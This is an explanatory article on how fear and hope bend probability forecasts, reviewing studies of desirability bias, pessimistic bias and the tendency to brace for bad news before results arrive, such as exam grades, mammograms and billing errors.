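# When feared outcomes are judged more likely than wished-for ones

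## What does it mean for fear or hope to bend a forecast?

People often care how the events they forecast turn out, and psychologists have studied since at least the 1930s whether this affects their forecasts. The familiar example is wishful thinking, where someone expects a thing because they want it. Someone may also expect a thing because they dread it, though this gets less attention. Critics have accused people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe of both, but most of the research is about card games, contests and medical tests, where the ideas are easier to see.

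In *A qualitative study on nurses' experiences of mammography*, a nurse describes waiting for the result of her own mammogram. Most of the other women had gone home, but staff had told her and a handful of others to stay. She remembered a statistic, roughly one woman in ten, and then, as she put it, "I look at the 10 of us left here." Suppose she had said at that moment that her chance of having cancer was 60%. Most people would attribute that estimate to fear, and they could be right, but we couldn't tell from the number alone.

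Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed the experiments on wishful thinking, which they prefer to call by the more exact name desirability bias. By their definition, a person shows this bias when wanting an outcome makes them expect it more than they otherwise would. Pessimistic bias, or fearful thinking, is the same effect with dread in place of desire. In both cases, how good or bad the outcome would be changes its judged probability while the evidence stays the same. To tell whether fear raised the nurse's estimate, we would need to know what she would have said if the same scan and the same wait had concerned something harmless. If she would have said 30%, fear added 30 points. If she would have said 60% anyway, fear didn't change her estimate, though it may still have been badly wrong.

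### Why a gloomy forecast doesn't show bias

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in the relevant group. Of the 47 women who had a biopsy in *Symptom Distress Associated with Biopsy in Women with Suspect Breast Lesions*, 15 had cancer, a base rate of about 32%. A woman in that group who put her chance of cancer at one in three would sound gloomy to her friends, but her estimate would be about right.

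The nurse had a harder problem. Her figure of one in ten applies to women in general, but the women in that room had been kept back by the technician. Another nurse in the same study explains that women who are kept back go on to an ultrasound. Being kept back is evidence of cancer, so it should have raised the first nurse's estimate above what it was when she walked in. How much it should have risen depends on what share of the women kept back turn out to have cancer, which she probably didn't know. Her estimate could have ended up much too high just because she picked the wrong group.

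An overestimate that looks like fear can come from ignorance. *Breast cancer risk, worry, and anxiety* reports that 81% of women at low or average risk overestimated their lifetime chance of breast cancer. Their average guess was 46%, when the true figure for every one of them was under 15%. Dread could explain that gap, but women at high risk gave nearly the same average guess, 48%. Such similar answers from women in very different situations are also what one would expect from people who don't know the figures and guess somewhere near the middle.

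Dread and probability can be correlated even if fear hasn't bent the forecast. *What do people fear about cancer?*, a review of studies of the general population, describes people whose fear of screening came close to an expectation that the test would find cancer. It also describes people who took a positive screening result to mean cancer and became anxious as a result, so their dread followed the high probability. A survey that measured both at the same time couldn't distinguish between these two groups. A third factor may also produce both dread and a high estimate. For example, a woman whose mother had breast cancer has more reason to be afraid and more reason to give a high number.

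The evidence for hope has the same problem. In the American election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl point out that this pattern can arise without wishful thinking, because what voters know about a candidate can shape both whom they like and whom they expect to win, and some voters come to support whoever looks likely to win.

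Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show that someone's probabilities are off, but not why. Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply: if a doctor says "30%" about a hundred patients, around thirty of them should have cancer. Checking this takes many forecasts. If the nurse says 60% and the scan is clear, her forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because 60% leaves a 40% chance of a clear scan. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, a study of household finances, partly gets around this by comparing each person's expectations with what followed over repeated surveys, since group averages can't show which individuals are biased.

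### The experiment that can show it

To test whether fear or hope affects a forecast, an experimenter changes only the value of the outcome. Everyone sees the same evidence, but the experimenter randomly assigns people to a version in which the outcome is good, neutral or bad for them, asks each for a probability, and compares the averages. Random assignment spreads other differences, such as family history, temperament and knowledge of statistics, about evenly across the groups. Pessimistic bias means that the group with the bad outcome gives higher probabilities than the neutral group, and desirability bias means that the group with the good outcome does. Without the neutral group, a gap between the other two could come from hope, fear or both.

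Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* why it's also important to compare the groups with each other and not with the truth. Suppose people overestimate the share of black squares in a black and white grid where black stands for something bad. They might do so because black squares catch the eye, in which case they would overestimate them whatever black stood for.

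In one experiment, students saw grids in which the black squares marked hospital beds contaminated with an often fatal virus. About half of them estimated the chance that they themselves would get such a bed, and the rest estimated it for a student called Sarah. Both groups saw the same grids, with 5%, 52% or 95% of the squares black, so any difference between their estimates would have to come from whose life was at risk. The students gave slightly higher estimates for themselves than for Sarah, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because the scenario was hypothetical, the experiment can't rule out an effect when people really are in danger. Experiments that vary how bad the outcome is, instead of whom it affects, have sometimes found a severity effect, in which people give a higher probability to the outcome described as worse.

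### What a higher number can mean

Suppose people facing a bad outcome estimate its probability at 40% when the evidence supports 30%. The obvious interpretation is that they believe the 40% figure and would bet and prepare accordingly.

People may also believe a bad outcome has a 30% chance but report 40%. Someone who has to warn others might do this to be safe. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) note in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that people may also avoid voicing optimism for fear of jinxing the outcome. In bracing, people lower their expectations shortly before news arrives so that bad news hurts less. It isn't obvious whether bracing changes the belief or only the answer.

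Two patients can read the same leaflet and still draw on different evidence, because one of them remembers an aunt who died. An experimenter can control what the leaflet says but not what patients remember. If the patient thought of the aunt because they dreaded the result, this still counts as pessimistic bias, since the value of the outcome prompted the memory. It doesn't count if the patient thought of her because they had just come from a family funeral.

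The answer scale can also create an apparent bias where there is none. Many studies ask people to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). If nobody is biased, the answers should average zero, or so the reasoning goes. Harris and colleagues ask what would happen if everyone knew their own future. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer, and these people would circle +3. The other 94% would know they were safe and might circle −1. The average is then

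0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76,

which a researcher would read as group-wide optimism, although everyone has answered honestly and with perfect knowledge. The 6% would need to circle a number above +15 to balance the rest, and the scale stops at +3. Ordinary percentages have a related problem: random error pulls average estimates of rare events up towards the middle of the scale (base-rate regression), so people can look fearful when their answers are merely noisy.

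Random assignment controls for most errors caused by the scale, because the scale should distort both groups' answers in the same way. It does much less to separate what people believe from what they report.

### How wanting something can make it seem less likely

Krizan and Windschitl argue that wanting an outcome can lower people's expectations of it as well as raise them. They divide forecasting into searching for evidence, weighing it and forming an answer, and they list nine ways desire might affect this process, five of which can lower expectations.

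Someone who will receive $1,000 if Company A wins a contract may rate its chances lower than a bystander does, because bad news about the company, such as recent layoffs, upsets them more, and people tend to give bad news more weight than good news anyway. An anxious person may also picture the loss repeatedly, and imagining how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely.

Another route is focalism, which means focusing on one side of a contest and neglecting the other. Krizan and Windschitl imagine offering people a million dollars if a Honduran wins a medal in Olympic figure skating. The offer would make people think about Honduras, and the more they thought about its climate and sporting history, the worse the chances would look. They tested the idea with a trivia contest in which students earned more money if their teammate won. The students were too optimistic about their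 teammate in easy categories such as fast food chains and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music. They seem to have overlooked that the opponent would also find baroque music hard.

The list also includes bracing, under the name strategic pessimism. The remaining route is more innocent, since caring about an outcome may make people think more carefully, and careful thought can lower a hope that was too high.

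These are mostly proposals, and Krizan and Windschitl say that few researchers had tested them as explanations of biased forecasts. But they affect how to interpret a null result. If having money on a game makes a fan notice the team's strengths but also forecast more cautiously for fear of disappointment, the two effects can cancel out, and the experimenter will find no effect.

### Why a prediction can be biased when the probability isn't

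When Krizan and Windschitl pooled the experiments on games of chance, they found that the effect of hope or fear on people's forecasts depended on how the experimenter asked the question. In the standard set-up, people learn what share of a deck of cards is marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something. Then they predict whether they will draw one. In the earliest version, from 1951, only a tenth of the cards in one deck were picture cards. Almost half the children expected to draw a picture card when it would win them a point, but none expected to when it would lose them a point.

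The pooled result is an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the odds of cancer for the biopsy patients above were 15 to 32, or about 0.47. Wanting the marked card multiplied the odds that people predicted it by 2.26. For example, if 40% of people predict a marked card when it would cost them, about 60% predict it when it would pay. When experimenters asked for a probability or a confidence rating instead, the effect was practically zero. For contests and other events outside games of chance, people's probability estimates shifted slightly in the hopeful direction, but this finding comes from five experiments with quite different results.

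One possible explanation for the missing effect in card games is that people who have just heard that half the cards carry a mark can simply answer "50%". Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, therefore used events whose probability participants weren't told. They assigned each of 269 students to a college basketball team by coin flip and promised them a candy bar if that team won. The students then watched about six minutes of the game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball and trailed by one point. Some students then had to say which team would win, and others which team was more likely to win. Both groups had only two answers to choose from.

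Among students who made a prediction, 75% picked their own team, compared with 49% of those who judged which team was more likely to win. The whole difference came from students on the white team, which was in the weaker position. On that team, 74% of those asked for a prediction picked white, but only 31% of those asked about likelihood did.

The two questions are logically the same, but Park and colleagues think people hear a prediction question as leaving room for a hunch and a likelihood question as calling for an assessment of the evidence. When they asked 101 people how the two questions came across, the prediction question seemed modestly more like a request for a hunch. Their account revises an earlier one in *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, which held that people are often realistic about likelihood but guess in the direction they want when a prediction feels arbitrary. Experts'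 predictions can also differ from their likelihood judgments. In a study Park and colleagues cite, many petroleum explorers predicted that a well would succeed while giving it a probability below 30%.

This should make one careful with reports of fear. In *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?*, a woman recalls her first thought on getting a letter that called her back: "Oh, I have breast cancer!" That is a prediction. Had someone asked her for a probability, she might have given a perfectly sensible one. (Park and colleagues studied hope, so whether dread splits the two answers in the same way is a guess.)

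Asking for a probability doesn't always remove the bias, though. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues used an obstacle race between two athletes, Hobie, who led throughout, and Cody, who was close behind. Students whose athlete lost would have to write about a defeat of their own, while the others would look at pictures such as animal memes. Predictions were again more biased than likelihood judgments. Among Cody's supporters, 82% of those asked for a prediction said he would win, while 44% of those asked about likelihood said he was more likely to win. But this time the likelihood judgments were biased too, since only 15% of Hobie's supporters gave Cody the better chance. Park and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that these students knew in advance that they would have to make a forecast, and may have watched the race in a biased way from the start.

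Wishes don't explain every gap between the two kinds of answer. *Prediction that conflicts with judgment* reports that people are less likely to predict against the most likely outcome when they focus more on how it compares with the alternatives and less on its low absolute chance. They can predict against it without wanting any particular outcome.

The newest evidence suggests that desire can affect both the answer people give and how they read the evidence. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, had 147 people predict the colour of a square that a computer would pick at random from a two-colour grid, with one colour more desirable than the other. They fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough for one answer. People needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, which is a bias in the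 answer. They also more readily took what they saw as favouring that colour. So wishful predictions can reflect biased beliefs as well as hopeful guesses, at least for coloured squares and small stakes.

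## Do expectations fall as news approaches?

In most of the experiments above, people make only one forecast. But someone waiting for news may change their forecast several times before it arrives, even if they learn nothing new. A student might leave an exam expecting a B, then expect a C by the time the professor hands the papers back. Psychologists who track these changes usually find that expectations fall as the news gets closer. It's harder to tell whether they fall too far, because people often start out expecting too much.

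### How far expectations fall

An early demonstration comes from *Abandoning Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez, 1996), in which students estimated their score on a class exam four times. According to *Forsaking Optimism*, a review of this research by Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd (2006), the students made the first estimate a month before the exam and the second on exam day, after taking it. They made the third when the professor arrived with their grades, 50 minutes before they received them, and the last while the professor was calling out names and returning the papers.

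A month before the exam, the students expected higher scores than they went on to get. After the exam their estimates became realistic, and they were still realistic when the professor walked in. In the last few moments before the students learned their scores, their estimates dropped again, to below the actual scores.

The first drop is easy to understand, because students who have just taken an exam know which questions gave them trouble and can no longer study for it. The last drop is harder to explain. The grades already existed, and the students probably learned little about their own results in those 50 minutes. Their estimates had also been about right before the drop, so they had no optimism left to correct.

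In a study from the same paper, second-, third- and fourth-year students estimated their starting salary in their first job after graduating, once at the start of the spring term and again at the end, when the fourth-years were two weeks from graduation. Only the fourth-years lowered their estimates. In the University of Florida's announcement of the results, *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996), Shepperd says that among the fourth-years, only the job-seekers became more pessimistic. This fits the idea that people lower their expectations when the outcome is near. But it fits ordinary learning just as well, because students who had spent the spring applying for jobs had probably also found out what those jobs pay.

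In the largest of these studies, *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations*, Villano, Kraus and colleagues (2024) followed 625 students through the four or five midterm exams in their university chemistry courses. Within half an hour of finishing each exam, students got a text message asking what grade they expected, from 0 to 100. Two to four days later, another message told them that their grade would be out in two hours and fifteen minutes. When the time was up, they had to say again what grade they expected before they could see the result.

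The researchers calculated expectation drift by subtracting the first estimate from the second. Students made both estimates after the exam, so they couldn't change their grade between them. This removes one ordinary reason for the fall in the 1996 study, where students made the first estimate while they could still hope to study harder.

Villano and colleagues collected 2,695 pairs of estimates. On average, the second estimate was 2.74 points lower than the first. Students lowered their estimate in 43% of cases, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 45%. When they changed it, it was often by 5 or 10 points, as one would expect from people who think in half-letter grades.

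Expectations tend to fall as news approaches, but usually only slightly. A student who left the exam expecting an 80 would, on average, expect a little over 77 when the grade came out. The most common change was zero, but nearly four out of five students who changed their estimate lowered it. An average drop of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a sample this large.

The researchers collected only two estimates per exam, so they couldn't tell when the drop happened. A student may have lowered their estimate in the last minute before getting the result, as in the 1996 study, or on the evening after the exam, when a friend mentioned a different answer to one of the questions.

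### Whether they end up too low

A drop of 2.74 points isn't necessarily a bias. A student who first expected an 85, lowered this to 82 and then got an 80 was still too hopeful. To find out whether people lower their expectations too far, a researcher needs to know what they should have expected. The 1996 study had actual scores to compare with the estimates. Another method is to invent a risk, so that the experimenter controls nearly all the evidence people have about it.

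Taylor and Shepperd tested this in 1998 with an invented medical condition called TAA deficiency. They told all participants that 20% of students test positive for it. Some participants expected to take the test and others didn't. The condition had severe consequences in one version of the experiment and mild ones in another. Those expecting the test initially thought they would wait three to four weeks for the result. At the end of the experiment, they learned that it would arrive in a few moments.

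As Carroll and colleagues report, only the people expecting a test put their chance of having the condition significantly above 20%. Their estimates then climbed further as time passed, while the estimates of people who expected no test stayed where they were. (With a disease, losing hope makes the number go up. With an exam score, it makes the number go down.)

For the nurse waiting after her mammogram, being kept back was evidence that something might be wrong. People expecting a test may have taken the test as a similar sign, but this wouldn't explain why their estimates kept rising after they already knew about it. It also wouldn't explain why people abandoned their optimism only when the condition was severe, since a dangerous disease with a 20% base rate is no more common than a harmless one with the same rate.

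Money can have the same effect as illness, at least for people who are short of it. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told 78 students that the university registrar had made an error affecting 25% of the student body. Some students, chosen at random, read that those affected would get a $78 bill in three weeks, and the rest read that the affected students would get a $78 refund. All of them estimated their own chance of being affected and answered questions about how tight their budget was and how much $78 would matter to them.

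Students who might get a refund gave estimates close to 25% whether or not they needed the money. Among those who might get a bill, the needier students gave higher estimates. When the researchers divided the students into a needy half and a comfortable half, only the needy students facing a possible bill seemed to give estimates above 25%, and this difference from 25% narrowly missed statistical significance.

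A later experiment in the same paper, with 35 students who all faced a possible bill, found a clearer difference. Needy students put their chance of getting a bill at 39% on average, compared with 20% for comfortable students. Fourteen of the 18 needy students gave a figure above 25%, as did six of the 17 comfortable ones. Both groups thought they were less likely than the average student to suffer misfortunes such as a heart attack or a divorce, so the needy students weren't pessimistic about everything. However, need had no significant relationship with the students' ratings of how likely a bill was on a scale from 1 to 11. With 35 students, it's hard to know how reliable either result is.

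Experimenters also can't randomly assign people to be poor, and needy students may have had good reasons to expect a bill. In the remaining experiment, with 140 students, they reported more past trouble with university billing than other students. The university had also made a real and well-publicised mistake about two months earlier, when it overpaid several hundred students on financial aid by as much as $300 and then took the money back. This is probably why estimates in this experiment were high in most groups. Needy students also thought a bill was more likely for the typical student on financial aid, even though they wouldn't have to pay that student's bill.

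Shepperd and colleagues checked whether past experience could explain the whole difference. When they adjusted for past billing trouble, the gap between needy and comfortable students shrank but didn't disappear. They also had some students write about an unexpected financial loss and others about a disappointment unrelated to money. If memories of unpleasant bills were producing the high estimates, writing about a financial loss should have made the comfortable students more pessimistic. Their estimates barely differed, at 36% after writing about a financial loss and 34% after the other topic. The needy students gave 42% and 54%, a difference opposite to the predicted direction but not significant.

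Needy students expected more bills, but those in the refund group did not expect more refunds. If they had simply believed that the registrar was more likely to get their accounts wrong, they would presumably have expected more of both.

Each student in these experiments gave only one estimate, so the experiments don't show expectations falling. They do show that people who would be hurt by a loss can estimate its probability as well above the figure they have just read.

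Expectations about a public event can also fall simply because people are following the evidence. Krizan and Sweeny (2013), in *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, surveyed Californians repeatedly in the month before a vote on legalising cannabis. As the vote neared, well-informed people became less confident that the measure would pass. The polls pointed the same way, and the measure failed, so these people's expectations had become more accurate.

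This also wasn't a simple case of people bracing for disappointment. If it had been, opponents of legalisation should have become more convinced that the measure would pass. A falling chance of it passing was good news for them, and being well informed affected their expectations more than those of supporters. Wishful thinking seems a better explanation for why some supporters' expectations changed more slowly.

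These studies therefore ended quite differently. Students in the 1996 exam study became more accurate until the last few moments before they got their grades, when their predictions fell below their real scores. People expecting a test for TAA deficiency ended with estimates above the 20% they had been told, and needy students also estimated more than 25%, with the reservations above. The informed Californians only became more accurate. The average drop alone doesn't show whether the chemistry students became too pessimistic or only more accurate.

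### Who lowers their expectations

In nine studies, published in 2017 as *Even Optimists Get the Blues*, Sweeny and Falkenstein tested whether the fall comes mostly from pessimists. They measured how optimistic or pessimistic people were in general, using statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", then looked at how their predictions changed as news approached.

Jarrett (2017), in *As news approaches, even optimists brace for the worst*, describes two studies in which law students predicted how they would do on the bar exam, which they had to pass to practise law. They predicted again a month before the results were due and once more on the day before. In other studies, psychology students guessed how well they had done on an intelligence or maths test, or how attractive other students would rate them. Sometimes they believed they were about to get the result, and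 sometimes that they would never see it.

Optimists had higher expectations than pessimists throughout, but both groups' expectations fell by about the same amount. For example, an optimist might drop from 85 to 80 and a pessimist from 75 to 70. So someone who is bracing for bad news can still sound more cheerful than other people.

Jarrett questions whether this evidence, which comes from students, applies to other people, and whether telling participants they will never see a result is a realistic comparison. The bar exam studies don't have the second problem, because those students were waiting for news that could decide their careers.

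Self-esteem seems to matter more than optimism. In the third of the 1996 studies, students with low self-esteem lowered their estimates more readily when they were about to get feedback. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar 1994 result from Spencer and Steele. People with low self-esteem were more likely than others to underestimate their score on a test they had taken if they expected to find out the score, but otherwise their estimates were much like everyone else's.

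Among the chemistry students, recent experience best predicted how much they lowered their estimates. Villano and colleagues looked at four factors, and each was related to the drop when considered alone. Students lowered their estimates more on early exams in the course, when they were less sure of their first estimate, when they felt worse in the two hours before the grade came out, and when their previous grade had been lower than they expected.

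When the researchers analyzed all four together, only the previous grade still had a clear relationship with drift. For every point by which that grade had fallen short of their expectation, students lowered their next estimate by an extra 0.12 points. While waiting for the second grade, a student who had expected an 85 on the first exam but got a 65 would lower their estimate by about 2.4 points more than a student who had expected a 65 and got it.

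Bad mood did have a tiny but detectable effect once the researchers dropped the number of exams and confidence from the analysis. It accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in how much students changed their estimates, compared with about 6% for the previous disappointment. A student who rated their negative feelings 50 points higher on the 100-point scale would lower their grade estimate by only about one extra point. The familiar idea that dread makes people pessimistic would suggest a larger effect. But the researchers measured feelings only during the final two hours or so, and students may have lowered their estimates earlier.

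### Whether it softens bad news

In the University of Florida's announcement, Shepperd recommends predicting the worst just before your boss tells you about a promotion or your mechanic tells you about the repairs, so that anything better is a pleasant surprise. This advice assumes that an expectation someone adopts at the last minute changes how they feel afterwards.

In *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010), Sweeny and Shepperd compared students' exam predictions with their feelings before and after they saw their scores. After adjusting for the actual score, students who had predicted higher scores felt worse when they learned the result. They hadn't felt any better just before the news, either.

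In two laboratory experiments and a field study, Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) found that people who expected something bad felt worse while they waited for it. After the event, their earlier expectations had no measurable effect on how they felt.

The chemistry students may help to explain the disagreement, because Villano and colleagues kept asking how they felt after they saw their grades, with a short survey every 45 minutes for the rest of the day. The researchers compared students who had lowered their estimate with those who had raised it, taking into account how far the grade was from the first estimate.

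Over the first 12 hours, students who had lowered their estimate generally felt less bad, but only if their grade was less than about 9 points below their first estimate. In the first hour, the benefit extended to shortfalls of up to 11 points. By the last four hours, lowering the estimate no longer helped anyone with a disappointing grade, and only students whose grade had beaten their first estimate by 13 points or more still felt better for having done it.

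For example, a student might leave an exam expecting an 85 and lower this to 80 while waiting for the grade. If the grade is a 78, the lower expectation probably makes the next hour easier, but if it's a 60, the student feels about as bad as they would have otherwise. So bracing seems to help briefly with minor disappointments, but not with the news people most want protection from. A researcher who measured feelings immediately could find a benefit that one who measured them a few hours later would miss.

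However, nobody assigned these students to lower or raise their estimates. A student who remembers a mistake on the way home will probably lower their estimate and also be less upset when the grade confirms it. In that case, the student is less upset because they learned the bad news early, and expecting a low grade for no reason wouldn't have helped.

Lowering expectations may also make later predictions less accurate. The more students lowered their estimate while waiting for one grade, the less accurate their first estimate was on the next exam. Villano and colleagues think this is because changing an expectation makes a surprise harder to learn from. Someone who expects an 85, lowers that to 75 and then gets a 76 may feel that they judged the exam well, although their original estimate was 9 points too high. If they pay attention only to their last estimate, they won't notice that they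 tend to leave exams overconfident.

The increase in error is small, though. Lowering an estimate by 10 points was associated with a roughly 0.9-point larger error in predicting the next exam grade. This correlation may not be causal, because students who are bad at guessing their grades may be more likely both to revise their guesses and to be wrong the next time.

### When the fall appears

Carroll and colleagues argue that whether people lower their expectations depends partly on whether they expect to find out the answer, and how soon. In a 1972 experiment by Nisan, which Shepperd and colleagues describe, people predicted a lower score on an anagram test if they were about to take it than if they would take it in four weeks. The jump in estimates for TAA deficiency also came when the result was suddenly minutes away.

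Expectations do not necessarily keep falling until the last second. Bennett (2022) tested whether they do in *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations*, using a card game in two experiments with 120 people in total. In each round, participants saw ten red and blue cards, some of them face down. After 12 seconds, the computer picked one at random. One colour won 10 points, worth about three cents, and the other won nothing.

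In the first experiment, participants used a slider once per round to estimate their chance of winning, at times ranging from 12 seconds before the result to the instant before it. On average, their estimates followed the true probabilities closely and stayed flat throughout the wait. The estimated change over the full 12 seconds was about one percentage point, and the data were compatible with no change.

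People can report the correct figure without believing it, so in the second experiment Bennett instead let them give up the gamble, once per round, for a guaranteed payment slightly below its average value. Someone who is losing hope should find this offer more attractive as the result gets closer. Participants accepted about a third of the offers, and were no more likely to accept them at the end of the wait than at the beginning.

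Bennett doesn't think this undermines the earlier findings, since a 12-second card game has little in common with waiting for a diagnosis. The shortest wait in which anyone had observed a fall was about 20 minutes. Bennett also cites Sweeny and Krizan's (2013) meta-analysis of the earlier studies, which found larger falls over longer delays, such as days or weeks. This suggests much of the fall builds up gradually, although a longer wait also gives people more time to learn something.

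The news usually also has to be about the person making the forecast. In the second billing experiment, some students estimated the chance that a friend would get the bill. Thirteen of the 16 needy students who estimated their own chance put it above 25%, compared with eight of the 16 who estimated a friend's. More generally, students' own finances were related to their estimates for themselves but not for a friend. The gap didn't clearly appear with Harris and colleagues' hospital beds, but those were imaginary. Bennett suggests that the card game may also have felt less personal because, unlike an exam grade or an attractiveness rating, it didn't reveal anything about the players themselves.

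The evidence on severity is less consistent. Taylor and Shepperd found that people gave up their optimism about TAA deficiency only when it had serious consequences, and the needy students were pessimistic about a bill that would hurt them but not about a refund they could use. Yet Bennett reports that Sweeny and Krizan's meta-analysis found larger falls when the stakes were low than when they were high. A meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many ways besides the stakes, including how long people waited and what they were waiting for. Taylor and Shepperd varied severity within a single experiment, so theirs is the better test of its effect, but it is only one experiment. It is too early to say that expectations fall further when the possible news is worse.

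Carroll and colleagues add that people stay optimistic when they think they can still do something about the outcome. A student can plan to study a month before an exam, but not after handing it in. In 2006, Shepperd, Carroll and two colleagues tested a related kind of control by telling participants that they had an enzyme deficiency that gave them a 50% chance of serious medical problems. Some participants believed that medication could control these problems, and others believed that nothing could. Those who believed there was no treatment thought they were more likely to develop the problems, although everyone had been told the same 50%.

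Control itself may not have made the difference. Participants also considered the problems less serious when medication was available, so they may have been responding to how bad the outcome would be. Some may also have thought the medication would prevent the problems, in which case giving a lower number was reasonable.

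## Why do expectations fall before news: information or self-protection?

Suppose a student leaves an exam expecting an 85, but says 78 when the professor starts handing back the papers. She may have realised something about her answers, or she may be protecting herself so that a bad grade will hurt less. Carroll and colleagues sort the explanations for falling expectations into these two groups, responding to information and bracing for bad news. If the student is responding to information, 78 may be a better estimate than 85, but if she is protecting herself, it may reflect her fear more than her grade.

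### What someone can learn while waiting

The simplest explanation is that people learn new facts, such as how hard the exam was. But expectations sometimes fall when people learn almost nothing new, as in the last few minutes of the 1996 exam study.

Carroll and colleagues therefore stretch "information" to include a person's own mood and a closer look at facts she already had. The student notices how anxious she is and concludes that she must have done badly. She may also look more closely at what she already knew because someone will soon be able to check her prediction, and she may look boastful or foolish if it was too high. People who expect to answer for a judgment tend to think about it more carefully. As an outcome gets closer, people also tend to think less about how nice it would be and more about how likely it is.

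None of this guarantees a more accurate forecast. Anxiety is poor evidence of how an exam went if the student gets anxious before every grade. Someone who expects criticism may also look so hard for flaws that they end up too pessimistic. So a person can sincerely respond to what they take to be information and still be biased.

### What someone can gain by expecting less

The most obvious reason to lower one's expectations before news is to avoid disappointment. People tend to overestimate how long bad news will upset them, which would lead them to overvalue this protection.

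Some people lower their predictions out of superstition. They feel that saying "I'll get an A" will jinx their grade, so they predict a bad one to keep the good one possible. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is most tempting after the exam, when students have no ordinary way left to affect their grades.

They also count defensive pessimism as a kind of bracing, but it works differently. Defensive pessimists, whom Norem and Cantor described in 1986, are capable people who predict disaster before an important performance and use the resulting anxiety to work harder. A defensive pessimist might tell her friends three weeks before an exam that she is going to fail, and then study for it. A student who is only bracing says the same thing after handing in her paper, when studying can't help.

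This difference matters for judging forecasts. If the defensive pessimist passes, her prediction was wrong, but she may have passed because she made it. Bracing can't change the grade, only how the student feels about it. (Carroll and colleagues add that defensive pessimism may continue after the exam, if expecting to fail leads someone to prepare for the consequences.)

In their view, all these explanations come down to a need to be prepared. This is plausible, but they use the same need to explain why expectations sometimes rise, so it doesn't help much in predicting when expectations will fall. The separate explanations are easier to test.

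### Telling the explanations apart

If people lower their expectations because of new facts, those expectations should rise or fall with the evidence, whether the outcome is their own exam result or a public vote. If they are bracing for bad news, their expectations should fall mainly when the news could hurt them and they are about to hear it, and may fall further than the evidence supports. By this test, the last drop in the 1996 exam study looks more like bracing, while the graduating students' lower salary estimates look more like learning.

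Preliminary work from Carroll's laboratory suggests that people don't lower their expectations for a close friend, even when the friend's news is imminent. People also report little disappointment at a friend's bad news, whether or not it surprises them. This pattern fits bracing, since there is little disappointment to guard against. But people are presumably less anxious about a friend's result than about their own, so the pattern also fits the idea that they treat anxiety as evidence.

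Californians who supported legalising cannabis had the most to gain from bracing for defeat, but most of them don't seem to have done so. Iowa State University (2013) reports that they kept expecting the measure, Proposition 19, to pass even as several polls in October increasingly suggested it would fail.

Krizan, who led the study with Sweeny, suggests that supporters had to believe the measure had a chance, because otherwise they would have had no reason to vote. According to *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, supporters who stayed optimistic were more likely to vote and more disappointed when the measure failed. Perhaps hope is worth keeping while people think they can still do something, even if it's only casting one vote. However, the researchers surveyed people only four times in the month before the election, so they could have missed supporters who became less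 optimistic while the votes were being counted.

Shepperd, Grace and colleagues, in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions* (2005), asked 136 students whether they had ever lowered their predictions while a professor was returning an exam. Thirty said they never had. Of the 96 who gave a usable reason for doing so, 37% said they wanted to avoid disappointment and 26% mentioned anxiety, nervousness or insecurity about their score. Only 11% said they had learned something new. These answers favour bracing, but people aren't always right about why they do things.

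The researchers then ran an experiment to see whether anxiety was responsible. They gave students a cup of decaffeinated coffee and a 40-question test of verbal reasoning. Afterwards, they told some students that the coffee had been highly caffeinated and might make them tremble or feel anxious, and told the others the truth. Some students expected their scores in three days. Others had a sealed envelope that supposedly contained their score, and had to predict the score before opening the envelope.

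Students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated overestimated their scores by 3 points on average when the results were three days away, but underestimated them by only half a point when the envelope was in front of them. Students who thought they had drunk caffeine stayed optimistic, overestimating by 2.5 points when they had to wait and by 2.4 when they had the envelope.

The students who could blame the coffee were just as close to possible disappointment as the others, so that closeness alone doesn't explain the lower predictions. How students interpreted their anxiety seems to have mattered too. But the experiment doesn't show whether they took it as evidence of a bad score or as a cue to protect themselves, and Shepperd and colleagues think it can serve as both.

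Among students who knew the coffee was decaffeinated, those with the envelope reported about as much anxiety as those who had to wait three days (18.0 and 18.3 on a scale from 10 to 40). This is odd because, if rising anxiety lowers predictions, the envelope should have made them more anxious. Maybe students gave more weight to the same anxiety when the result was in front of them. But each group had only about 25 students, and the difference between the two envelope groups was only just statistically significant.

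### Whether people believe their lower estimates

Carroll and colleagues think people usually believe the predictions they give. A student who predicts a 78 probably has a range in mind, say 70 to 83, and picks one number from it. As the result approaches, the bad possibilities become more vivid and she picks a lower number from the same range. On this view, she believed both predictions. They make an exception for superstition, because someone who predicts failure to avoid a jinx doesn't have to believe it.

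They argue this, though, without an experiment that compares people's stated estimates with their private ones. The student could also still be biased even if both numbers were plausible, because she may have lowered her forecast from 80 to 72 out of dread of a bad grade and not because she had learned anything.

It may not always make sense to ask which number is the real belief. Carroll and colleagues mention a 1995 newspaper report about a man whose wife had disappeared in an avalanche while climbing in Pakistan. He hadn't given up hope, but he was "steeling for the worst." He could honestly have given a reporter either a hopeful answer or a grim one.

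Researchers can get closer to what people believe by penalizing inaccurate answers. Bennett did something similar in the card game, but the players' expectations hadn't fallen in the first place. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, instead paid people for honest estimates of their own intelligence, which they were likely to care about.

### When the truth is about to come out

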